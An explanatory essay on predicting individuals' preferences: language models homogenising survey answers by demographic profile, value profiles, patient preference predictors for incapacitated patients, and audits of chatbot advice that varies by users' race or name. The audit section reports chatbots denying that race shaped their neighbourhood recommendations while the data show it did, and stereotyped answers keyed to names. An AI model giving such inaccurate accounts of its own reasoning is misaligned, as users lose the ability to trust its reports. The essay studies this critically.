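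Zhong and colleagues also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In three of the four models, answers were significantly further from the group centroid after a real conversation than when the model was given a profile. But the people in PRISM hadn't answered the World Values Survey, so nobody could check whether the models' answers had moved towards the answers those people would have given.

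In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues added short "anchors" from each respondent's own survey answers to the demographic profile given to GPT-5.1, such as that the user strongly values family or is sceptical of government. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They attribute the rise to such values being typical of certain groups, so that the anchors reinforced the profile. The anchors may instead have corrected errors that had made the answers unlike those of both the group and the person. The experiment covered one model and never tested the anchors without the profile, so it can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that adding a few general statements about values to a demographic profile won't necessarily make a model's answers more distinctive.

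### Stereotyping or too little information

Zhong and colleagues call the pattern "alignment by stereotyping", meaning the application of a group's typical answers to individuals, not deliberate prejudice. A more innocent explanation is that answering near the group average is the best anyone can do with only a demographic profile.

Suppose a predictor has to guess a person's answer on a ten-point scale and has no information except the person's group. Answers in the group have mean μ and variance σ². If the guess is a, the expected squared error is

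σ² + (a − μ)²

The expected squared error of a guess is the group's variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the group mean. The guess doesn't affect the variance, so guessing the mean gives the smallest expected squared error. With a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, the expected squared error is 4 for a guess of 5 and 13 for a guess of 8.

This ideal predictor would have a homogenisation rate close to 100%, since almost everyone is further from the centroid than its guesses are. To bring the rate down to 50%, it could copy the answers of a randomly chosen member of the group. Its answers would then vary as much as real people's do, but its expected squared error would double from 4 to 8. A rate of 50% therefore isn't a sensible target for a predictor, even though it is normal for people. Matching the variety of people's answers isn't a sensible target either. In six of the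 seven models, answers varied less within groups than people's did, as one should expect from careful guesses based on little information.

Demographics leave most of an individual's judgement unexplained. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) found that they improve predictions of how offensive people find a text, but that the improvement is hard to see for one person and clear for groups. This is because individual quirks average out across a group. A demographic profile can therefore be useful for polling even when it is nearly useless for advising one person. Suppose individual quirks have a variance of 1, and demographics cut the rest of the error from 0.05 to 0.03. For one person, the total error falls from 1.05 to 1.03. For the average of 100 people, the quirks contribute only 0.01, so the total falls from 0.06 to 0.04, a reduction of a third.

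Careful guessing doesn't explain every model's answers. A good predictor would reproduce the differences between groups at roughly their true size. Zhong and colleagues compared the distances between the models' group averages with the real distances. GPT-5.1's were 0.95 times the real size, so its answers look much like careful guesses. Qwen2.5 72B's were 1.46 times the real size and QwQ's 1.77 times. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences, although one, Llama 3.1 70B, did so by only 3%. Having to choose a single option can inflate small differences, but GPT-5.1 had the same constraint and didn't exaggerate them.

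Qwen2.5 7B also doesn't fit this explanation, because true information made it less accurate, which shouldn't happen to a careful guesser. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models don't homogenise in order to be accurate. That goes slightly too far, as the model could have learned inaccurate information about the groups. Similar failures seem to be common. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the judgements of demographic groups. Adding a profile improved 10 of 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among 12 models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, it improved five, made no difference to two and made five worse.

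### Why guessing the average makes poor advice

Even where the innocent explanation is right, it only defends the group average as a prediction about someone who can't be asked. A chatbot's user is present and can answer a question. Suppose the group mean for willingness to take financial risk is 5, with a variance of 4, and the user puts her own at 9. If such answers have an error variance of 1, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

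(4 × 9 + 1 × 5) / (4 + 1) = 8.2

Asking her one question moves the estimate most of the way from the group's value to her own and reduces its expected squared error from 4 to 0.8. An adviser that still uses the group estimate of 5 after hearing her answer is making a mistake, and so is one that could have asked her but didn't.

Guessing the average also concentrates the errors on the same people. The guess has no error for someone whose view is exactly average, but it has a squared error of 25 for the person who answered (2, 9, 5), and every other system that used the same method would repeat that error. When a group is split, the average may suit nobody. If half the members want to avoid risk entirely and half want as much as possible, a medium-risk portfolio is wrong for all of them.

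Advisers often have to recommend a single option, which turns small differences in groups' preferences into large differences in the advice they receive. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, 60% of one group and 40% of the other preferred option A. An adviser who recommends the option each person is most likely to prefer, given their group, will recommend A to everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The 20-point difference in preferences becomes a 100-point difference in recommendations, even though the adviser has no false beliefs about either group. If A is the investment with the higher expected return, the second group will end up poorer than if its members had followed their own preferences.

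Zhong and colleagues measured survey answers, not advice, so their results don't show how often this happens. A model given a demographic profile could still ask questions, or lay out several options and let the user choose.

### How much a person's own statements add

If the problem is too little information, a model should do better when it has evidence about the person, and their demographic group should influence it less. Several studies have compared demographic information with evidence about the individual.

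Jiang and colleagues turned the World Values Survey answers of more than 93,000 people into statements such as "I feel very secure these days." They then tested whether models could predict which statements 800 of these people had chosen on 39 questions whose answers the models hadn't seen. Given 200 of a person's other statements, GPT-4o was right 63.5% of the time, slightly less than the 65.0% achieved by always choosing the most common answer worldwide.

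Training made a large difference. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 67.4% accuracy after training on demographic descriptions and 73.5% after training on people's statements. Those results are about 2.5 and 8.5 percentage points better than always choosing the most common answer. Without training, GPT-4o couldn't make good use of the evidence in the statements.

The benefit depends heavily on the subject. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37.2% to 72.8%. Its accuracy on economic values went from 58.3% to 58.0%, so someone's opinions on other matters did not help it predict their economic values.

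Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected much richer information. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their survey answers from information that never included the questions being predicted.

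Predictions of people's answers based on demographics were 60.4% accurate, barely better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. Predictions based on interviews were 69.4% accurate, and adding other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. People agreed with their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. Demographics covered about 5% of the gap between 59.3% and that ceiling, while interviews combined with other survey answers covered about two-thirds.

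The influence of the group also faded when the model was given interviews and surveys rather than demographics alone. Its agreement with the person's own answers rose from 61% to 73%, while its agreement with the answers of a model given no information fell from 75% to 64%.

Peng and colleagues' results were much less encouraging. They built "digital twins" of Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, reasoning ability and demographics. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

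| What the model predicted | No personal information | Demographics | Person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (trained Llama 3.1 8B) | 65.0% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| General Social Survey (Claude Opus 5.5) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Outcomes of 19 new studies (GPT-4.1) | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The last row measures how close the model's answer was on the scale, while the others count exact matches, so it makes sense to compare the gains along each row, not the levels between rows. Adding the 500 answers did not significantly improve closeness over demographics alone. They did help the model rank people, raising the correlation across people from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still weak.

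Peng and colleagues explain how a model can get better at ranking people without predicting their answers more accurately. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel they lack control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographics, a model answers 3 for both and is wrong by one point each time. Given all the information about each person, it answers 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still wrong by one point each time.

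The studies most likely got different results because Park and colleagues used data more relevant to what they were predicting. They predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and from an interview about the person's life, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests and reasoning problems to predict reactions to quite different situations. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1. Even Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys were no better than demographics for predicting how participants played economic games for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone.

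### Value profiles

A long record of past answers is hard for users to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) proposes replacing it with a *value profile*, a short description of a person's values in ordinary language. One model writes the profile from a sample of the person's past ratings. A second model, trained on other people's data, uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

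Profiles were compared with other information by how much each improved the second model's predictions. The improvement is the fall in the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. For example, if a profile raises that probability from 50% to 60%, −log p falls from 0.69 to 0.51, an improvement of 0.18.

Past ratings were the most informative. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information in all four of the large datasets, which covered toxic language, hate speech, moral judgements and American political opinions. Demographics generally added little, except for political opinions, where they were more informative than value profiles because they included party affiliation.

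Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. For political opinions, the groups largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. For toxic language, the groups cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxicity in general. People can therefore form groups with shared values that age, race and gender don't reveal.

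A user can also read a value profile and correct it, which matters because the profile is a guess and different values can lead to the same ratings. For example, someone might call a joke offensive because it demeans a group or because it contains a swear word. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles or edit the inferred ones, which would also let them decide what to reveal.

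### Preferences about a chatbot's answers

PRISM's participants, who were born in 75 countries, first described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then held up to about six conversations each, some on topics they chose freely and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply from 1 to 100.

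Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about the replies even when they asked the same question, as did seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked "Does God exist?" No model suited everyone, and in the American sample the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when shown with three others.

The participants' stated preferences hardly predicted their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of the ratings. Personal information improved the prediction of a participant's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points. This is partly because participants mostly wanted the same things. On average, they rated the importance of fluency, factual accuracy and helpfulness at 87 to 90 out of 100. Six conversations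 are also too few to measure an individual's taste reliably.

Specific requests were also more informative than general statements of values. Participants who said a quality was important to them did not consistently favour replies that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, though they did tend to favour models that other people considered strong on it. But people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less credit for length in their ratings. "Keep it under a page" is therefore more useful to a chatbot than "I value concise communication". The same probably applies to advice, where "I need this money in three years" is more useful than "I value security", although these ratings can't show that.

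### What asking costs

Demographic profiles are popular partly because they take little time and money to collect. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for a survey and conversations that took 70 minutes on average. Peng and colleagues' 500 questions took almost two and a half hours to answer. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Few people would complete any of these surveys or interviews before asking a chatbot where to keep their savings, and those who did might answer carelessly by the end.

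Much shorter interviews and questionnaires keep most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% from demographics. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its questions by estimating a person's values and how uncertain that estimate is. After each answer, it picks the question expected to be most informative about the answers being predicted. It stops when even the best remaining question is expected to add little information compared with the first. For British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, the system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire, or roughly eight questions, and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from the full set of answers.

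Asking someone eight good questions is reasonable when the decision is important. However, the system had learned which questions to ask from thousands of people who had completed the same survey, and no such data exist for most decisions people bring to a chatbot. On another questionnaire, about subjects such as medicine and risk, information about the person helped much less with every method Xu and colleagues tried.

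Collecting a person's own values can intrude on privacy more than collecting demographics. Park and colleagues' interviewer asked about arrests among participants' family and friends, and the researchers have not released the interviews. Leaving out demographics protects privacy only partly, because a model can sometimes guess them from a person's values. When *ExpertIVS* tested this using descriptions of people's values alone, the model's accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons.

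Answering a question about the decision at hand usually reveals much less than a general profile does. The saver who wants to buy a flat in three years has to disclose her plan and how much she can afford to lose, but not her religion, her politics or her life story. The system also needs that information only until it has answered her, whereas a stored value profile remains available for every later conversation.

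## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would want

Doctors can't ask a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia what they want, whereas a financial adviser can ask a saver. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked decision-making capacity when key treatment decisions were due.

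Some of these patients have written an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept. Most people never write one, and many directives are vague or don't cover what happened. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

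In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who cannot speak, usually a relative, has to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into a factual question about what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if she were able to, and a moral claim that this choice is the right one. If nobody knows enough about her values to answer the factual question, the decision-maker has to follow the best-interests standard and choose what would benefit her most.

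### How often relatives are wrong

Researchers ask people which treatments they would want in imagined medical situations, then ask their relatives to guess the answers. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, relatives guessed wrong about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues say relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. *I Wish I Knew* tested how well 667 Swiss people over 50 knew their partners' wishes on three treatment questions. On average they got 1.9 right, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing randomly between two answers for each question.

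Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of Earp's co-authors, told the medical journalist Kusterbeck that relatives who love a patient find it hard to accept the patient's death, even if they know the patient would choose it. He said others may accept it too readily because of an inheritance or medical bills. Many relatives also find it very stressful to decide for the patient, and some feel guilt and doubt afterwards.

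### The patient preference predictor

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool to help, the *patient preference predictor*. It would work in four steps:

1. Survey a large, representative sample of the public. Ask which treatments people would want in various medical situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender, education, religion, health and general attitudes.
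2. Fit a model that relates these characteristics to the treatment choices.
3. When a patient can no longer decide, enter the same characteristics for that patient.
4. Report the resulting probability to the relatives and doctors.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer who develops a chest infection and may need intensive care. If 70% of similar women in the survey would decline it, the predictor gives a 70% chance that she would too. In this simple form, the prediction doesn't use anything she has said about intensive care.

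### The first machine-learning test

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) were the first to build such a predictor with machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The models predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.

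One of the three models used only demographic data, another was designed for information that hospitals probably have in their electronic records, and the third added richer information about the individual. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the Code & Cure podcast by a physician and an AI researcher, describes the inputs. The demographic details included age, sex, marital status and children, and the clinical ones included illnesses, smoking and vaccinations. The personal details included how often people prayed, how lonely they were, and how much it mattered to them not to die alone or be a burden.

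All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, about 800 of whom had also answered the question. For comparison, the table includes a much simpler method, assuming that everybody wants CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that 65.2% of 1,469 people in the same Swiss survey wanted it. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples. The podcast's figures for partners and the demographic model are also approximate.

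| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Partners in the Swiss survey | about 58% |
| Relatives in earlier studies | about 67% |
| Always answering "yes" | about 65% |
| Demographic model | above 60% |
| Most accurate model | 70.6% |

The most accurate model was right about five more times in 100 than a rule that ignores the patient. The demographic model may have been no more accurate than that rule. Partners did worse than the rule, but many of them answered "I don't know", an option the models didn't have. If Starke and colleagues counted those answers as wrong, partners' 58% partly reflects uncertainty.

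Accuracy also counts two different mistakes equally. Hospitals normally attempt CPR unless they know the patient has refused it, so a predictor is useful mainly for identifying people who would refuse. Suppose 65 of 100 patients want CPR and 35 don't. A model that is right about 70 of them might identify 15 of the 35 refusers but wrongly label 10 of the other 65 as refusers. Doctors who followed it would spare 15 people an unwanted resuscitation and withhold CPR from 10 who wanted it. Most people would not consider that an improvement over assuming everyone wants CPR, although accuracy would rise from 65% to 70%.

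According to Code & Cure, demographic details such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and personal values. The model with the personal information was still the most accurate, so the values seem to have helped. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race to build more complex predictors, on the assumption that more data will better reveal what patients want. In the Swiss test, the extra data improved accuracy by perhaps ten percentage points at most, and much of that data came from questions that hospitals don't usually ask.

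The test also covered only one decision. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* found that most older Swiss adults wanted CPR, but most would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A model that predicts whether a patient would want CPR may therefore be little help with a decision like S's tube feeding.

### What counts as a correct prediction

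The survey answers are a questionable target for a model to predict. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that those who did know were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. This could be because people who dislike the idea of CPR read more about it, but information also seems to change minds. Becker and colleagues, in *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, found that hospital patients were 37% more likely to choose no resuscitation after a discussion that covered the likely outcomes. A model that reproduced the survey answers perfectly would often predict a choice that the person would not have made with better information.

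*Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, a Swiss survey, found that 54.6% of these professionals said they would not want CPR themselves, whereas most of the public say they would.

Preferences can also change after a survey. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. These changes are as much a problem for relatives and written directives as for models.

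Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who never recovers, and patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined cases and, where possible, on people who are about to lose capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the objection that this is circular, because if people are bad at imagining what they would want, testing a model on guesses like those it was trained on shows only that it can predict guesses. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives face the same difficulty, so it is fair to judge a predictor by whether it does better than relatives.

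That reply works for comparing methods, but it leaves open what those methods should predict. Earp and colleagues say the aim is to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would actually have chosen. For instance, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip just because a patient's terror of needles would have made them refuse it. That seems right, but it means a predictor could match people's survey answers and still fail to find the treatment that fits their deeper values.

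### Whether group statistics are the wrong kind of reason

Some philosophers object to the original predictor even if it is accurate. Suppose it estimates that 80% of women of S's age and background would refuse tube feeding. S might have based her decision on her faith, a horror of dependence or something she had seen happen to a grandparent, but hardly on what most women like her would choose. The strictest version of this objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, is that people deciding for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have used.

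One reply is that this confuses a reason for a choice with evidence about it. Earp and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is helpful even if nobody knows his reasons. Relatives also rely on evidence that the patient would never have cited, such as how upset she was by a film about someone in a coma.

But her reaction to the film at least depends on what she was like. The demographic prediction would have been the same if S had held the opposite view, because it is based only on characteristics she shares with other women. This is the strongest point in the objection's favour, and better average accuracy doesn't remove it. Wilkinson and colleagues, however, question whether substituted judgment shows much respect for autonomy when relatives get patients' wishes wrong so often. A family that cares about S's reasons but reaches the wrong conclusion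 still gives her a treatment she would have refused.

Patients may also care about how other people reach the decision. One may want her husband to decide even if he gets it wrong, while another may want the most accurate method available. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people wanted a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Of 26 people who had made such decisions for a patient, 21 were in favour. Most people evidently don't feel that a statistical prediction insults their autonomy, but using one for a patient who opposes it would override a wish about how the decision is made, and one question in advance could reveal that wish.

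Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's own earlier decision first among sources of guidance, whether it was made in a directive or in a conversation about future care. Presumed wishes come second and best interests third. They argue that writing a directive is itself a decision, while a prediction is only evidence of what someone would want. Earp and colleagues accept this ranking, which gives a predictor a role only when the patient left no clear instructions.

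AI prediction may also help when nobody knows enough about the patient for substituted judgment. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions. The objection about S's own reasons matters less there, because a best-interests decision isn't presented as the one S would have made.

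### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues responded to the objection mainly by proposing a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4, in 2024. Developers would further train a general language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, transcribed conversations with doctors and answers to questions about imagined treatments. Relatives and doctors could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what the patient would want. It would also estimate how certain the patient would be, and how much say they would want their family to have.

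Developers could train the model on relevant material more often, so that a medical questionnaire counts for more than a shopping history. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine the P4 with Rid and Wendler's original idea. No complete P4 exists yet, though Earp and colleagues say some of them are working on one.

The proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, many of them critical. Two of the sceptics, Starke and Jox, later helped to build the Swiss predictor. They worried that a language model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even for a patient who held the opposite view. A P4 could then homogenise patients much as demographic profiles homogenised survey respondents. Earp and colleagues, in their 2026 reply, treat this as a technical problem that depends on how developers train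 the model, and want to settle it by experiment.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better training can't make P4s worth using. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what they wanted, relatives and doctors should read the messages. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model has to rely on patterns from other people, such as a supposed link between watching horror films, ordering Chinese takeaways and refusing life support. The answer would still sound like the patient, so a distressed family could easily mistake it for the patient's own view.

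Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would use vector search, which converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the passages closest to the question. Relatives would see the patient's exact words, with the date and context, sorted into evidence for and against the treatment. They could tell whether a remark was a joke or was made twenty years ago.

Earp and colleagues defend the P4 with an example that supports the search tool at least as well. They imagine a P4 that justifies its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive after a stroke like the one a friend's father had. A language model can invent such an email, whereas a search tool would show the original.

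But Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a large middle ground, where no single statement settles the question but many weak clues point the same way. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested something similar in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They gave GPT-4, now an old model, a series of choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted 20 new ones with about 70% accuracy, against 50% for random guessing. With only five earlier choices, its accuracy was 53%. The 50 patients were artificial, though the researchers modelled them on real ones, and a structured series of choices is far more informative than most people's email.

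Both sides also cite the interview study by Park and colleagues. Earp and colleagues cite its accuracy of "about 85%", which is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The unadjusted accuracy from interviews, 69.4% in the later version, is much closer to the two-thirds that relatives achieve, and it concerns social attitudes. Marchegiani adds that the study put each interview directly into the model's prompt, so its results may not apply to a model trained on years of messages.

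### Privacy, authenticity and family relationships

A P4 needs access to the most private things a person has written. Earp and colleagues want patients to give permission while they still can, and to exclude any source they like. If a patient never gave permission, a relative could consent for them, or the model could use only public material. Hospitals could run the model on their own computers so the data never left the building. These measures protect the patient reasonably well, but they don't protect friends whose private emails are in the patient's inbox.

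Critics also doubt that people's online writing reflects what they really want, since many users present a curated version of their lives. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 can work without social media, and that some people express themselves more openly online than face to face. They add that people may also play up religious or family values when they plan their future care in front of relatives. This reply is fair for conversations with relatives present, but weaker for social media, where most posts have nothing to do with medical treatment.

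The effect on families is harder to judge. Relatives may be reluctant to go against a precise number, and a daughter who disagrees with it may feel she has to prove her case. Earp and colleagues suggest that families should normally be free to ignore the prediction, and that disagreement could prompt relatives to consider whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. They hope a predictor will make the decision less painful by easing the family's sense of responsibility, but concede that disagreeing with it could add to the stress. No trial has yet shown which effect is larger.

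### Patients with unusual views

A predictor can make fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes about patients whose preference is less common in their group. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with the same demographic profile would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. Relatives who are right 70% of the time, whatever the patient's view, would make 30 mistakes, 24 about patients who would refuse the treatment and 6 about patients who would want it. A demographic predictor would predict refusal for all 100 patients. It would make only 20 mistakes, but it would be wrong about every patient who would want the treatment. Checking accuracy for each demographic group, as the fair-use conditions for risk scores require, would not reveal this, because all 100 patients belong to the same group.

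Some of these group differences have troubling causes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of both cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model that learned this pattern would be more likely to recommend resuscitation for a Black patient who didn't want it. It would also treat justified mistrust of the health system as a settled preference.

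A personalised predictor could help patients with unusual views, but only if it had enough information about them. Medical records often contain less information about what marginalised patients want, so a P4 would have to rely more on general patterns for them. Some relatives in the study of 26 feared that predictors could introduce bias against minorities, or give hospitals an excuse to withhold expensive treatment.

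### Using a predictor in another culture

Adapting a predictor built in Switzerland for use in China would require a new survey, not just a translation, because age, religion or having children may relate to treatment choices differently there. It would also require questions that fit local medicine, since the Swiss ones came from the Swiss Medical Association's advance-directive form. In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues cite a proposal to train language models on knowledge specific to Chinese medical care. Merely telling a model that the patient is Chinese would be a poor substitute, because cultural prompts reproduce survey answers unreliably.

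Developers would also have to ask whether substituted judgment is the right goal. Earp and colleagues focus on cultures that highly value individual choice, and acknowledge the view that a family's well-being should count even when it conflicts with the patient's wishes. Where families usually decide together, it may be more useful to predict how much the patient would want them to decide. This preference also varies within countries, so developers would have to ask individuals rather than infer it from nationality.

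### Using a prediction alongside the family's judgment

Rid and Wendler described three possible roles for a predictor. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or a strong default that doctors follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Suppose a predictor gives a 70% chance that a patient would want CPR, but her relatives think she would refuse. If relatives are right two-thirds of the time and their mistakes are independent of the predictor's, Bayes' rule gives a 54% chance that she would want it, which leaves the question open. If her son clearly remembers her refusing CPR after a doctor explained it, and such memories are right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 11%. The weight given to the family's view should therefore depend on what they know. Their confidence alone is a poor guide to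 that, because even relatives who have known a patient for decades are often wrong.

If the prediction were a default that only strong evidence could override, it would outweigh relatives who know that the patient was unusual but can't prove it. A demographic model lacks that knowledge. Predictions are around 70% accurate, and current evidence supports using them only as an aid to discussion. Doctors could ask relatives for their own account before showing them the prediction, so that it doesn't influence what they remember.

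The case for a predictor is stronger when a patient has no relatives or close friends. Without a predictor, a doctor would then have to guess, and may be tempted to rely on their own preferences. In Switzerland, a clinician who did so would often assume that a patient would refuse CPR when most of the public would want it.

Critics such as Mertes argue that the money would be better spent on helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort to do this have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler think digital tools could make such planning easier and more useful. One suggestion is to combine the two approaches by having a P4 draft a directive while the person can still read it, correct it and discuss it with their family. People might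 approve a plausible draft without thinking hard about it, so the draft should explain the likely outcomes of each treatment before they agree to anything.

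## Identical requests that receive different advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice can say what they want, so a model has much less reason to guess their wishes than a doctor treating an unconscious patient. Counterfactual audits, in which researchers change only the identity in a request, show that models often guess anyway. The advice changes on matters as different as where to live, what salary to ask for and whether a patient needs a scan. Some of these changes are plainly wrong and a user might welcome others, but measuring the size of a change doesn't show which kind it is.

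### Stated and implied race

Kantharuban and colleagues audited university and neighbourhood recommendations for users who either stated their race or only hinted at it. A statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black" suggests that the user wants the model to consider their race, but a hint such as mentioning a charity where they have volunteered does not.

The researchers calculated the average share of people in the recommended places who were of the user's race. If a chatbot suggests three neighbourhoods to a Black user, and 10%, 20% and 60% of their residents are Black, the average is 30%. Stating a race raised this figure sharply for everyone except White users. Hints such as the charity had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect made little difference.

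The researchers then asked each chatbot, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the chatbot's answer. The last column gives the share when the request contained no hint of race.

| Model | Said race had an influence | Said it had none | No hint of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 15.1% | 13.1% |
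| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.4% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

When the chatbots denied any influence, the share was still 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than when there was no hint of race. The effect was weaker for universities, where GPT-4o mini's denials to Black users were essentially accurate, because the share was 11.2% with or without a hint of race.

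The chatbots usually acknowledged race when a non-White user had stated it, but at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it. Most users in the first column therefore knew they had raised the subject, while most in the second may not have realised they had revealed anything. A chatbot answering the follow-up question has no record of how it produced the list. It generates a new answer from the same conversation, so its denial is poor evidence about what happened.

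Even users who wanted the model to consider their race didn't necessarily get a good selection of neighbourhoods. Those that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Llama represented a large and varied population with a few well-known areas. The neighbourhoods Gemini recommended contained more than half of that population. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current chatbots.

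### Names in ChatGPT

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's own models in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone the chatbot is assessing, such as a job applicant. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually because its memory had stored it. The researchers took the first message from real chats, attached different names and generated new answers.

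One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the stored name was Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering, compared with about half when it was Ashley.

GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. Chatbots vary their answers anyway, so some pairs will look stereotypical by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that went against the stereotype:

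score = P(stereotypical pair) − P(reversed pair)

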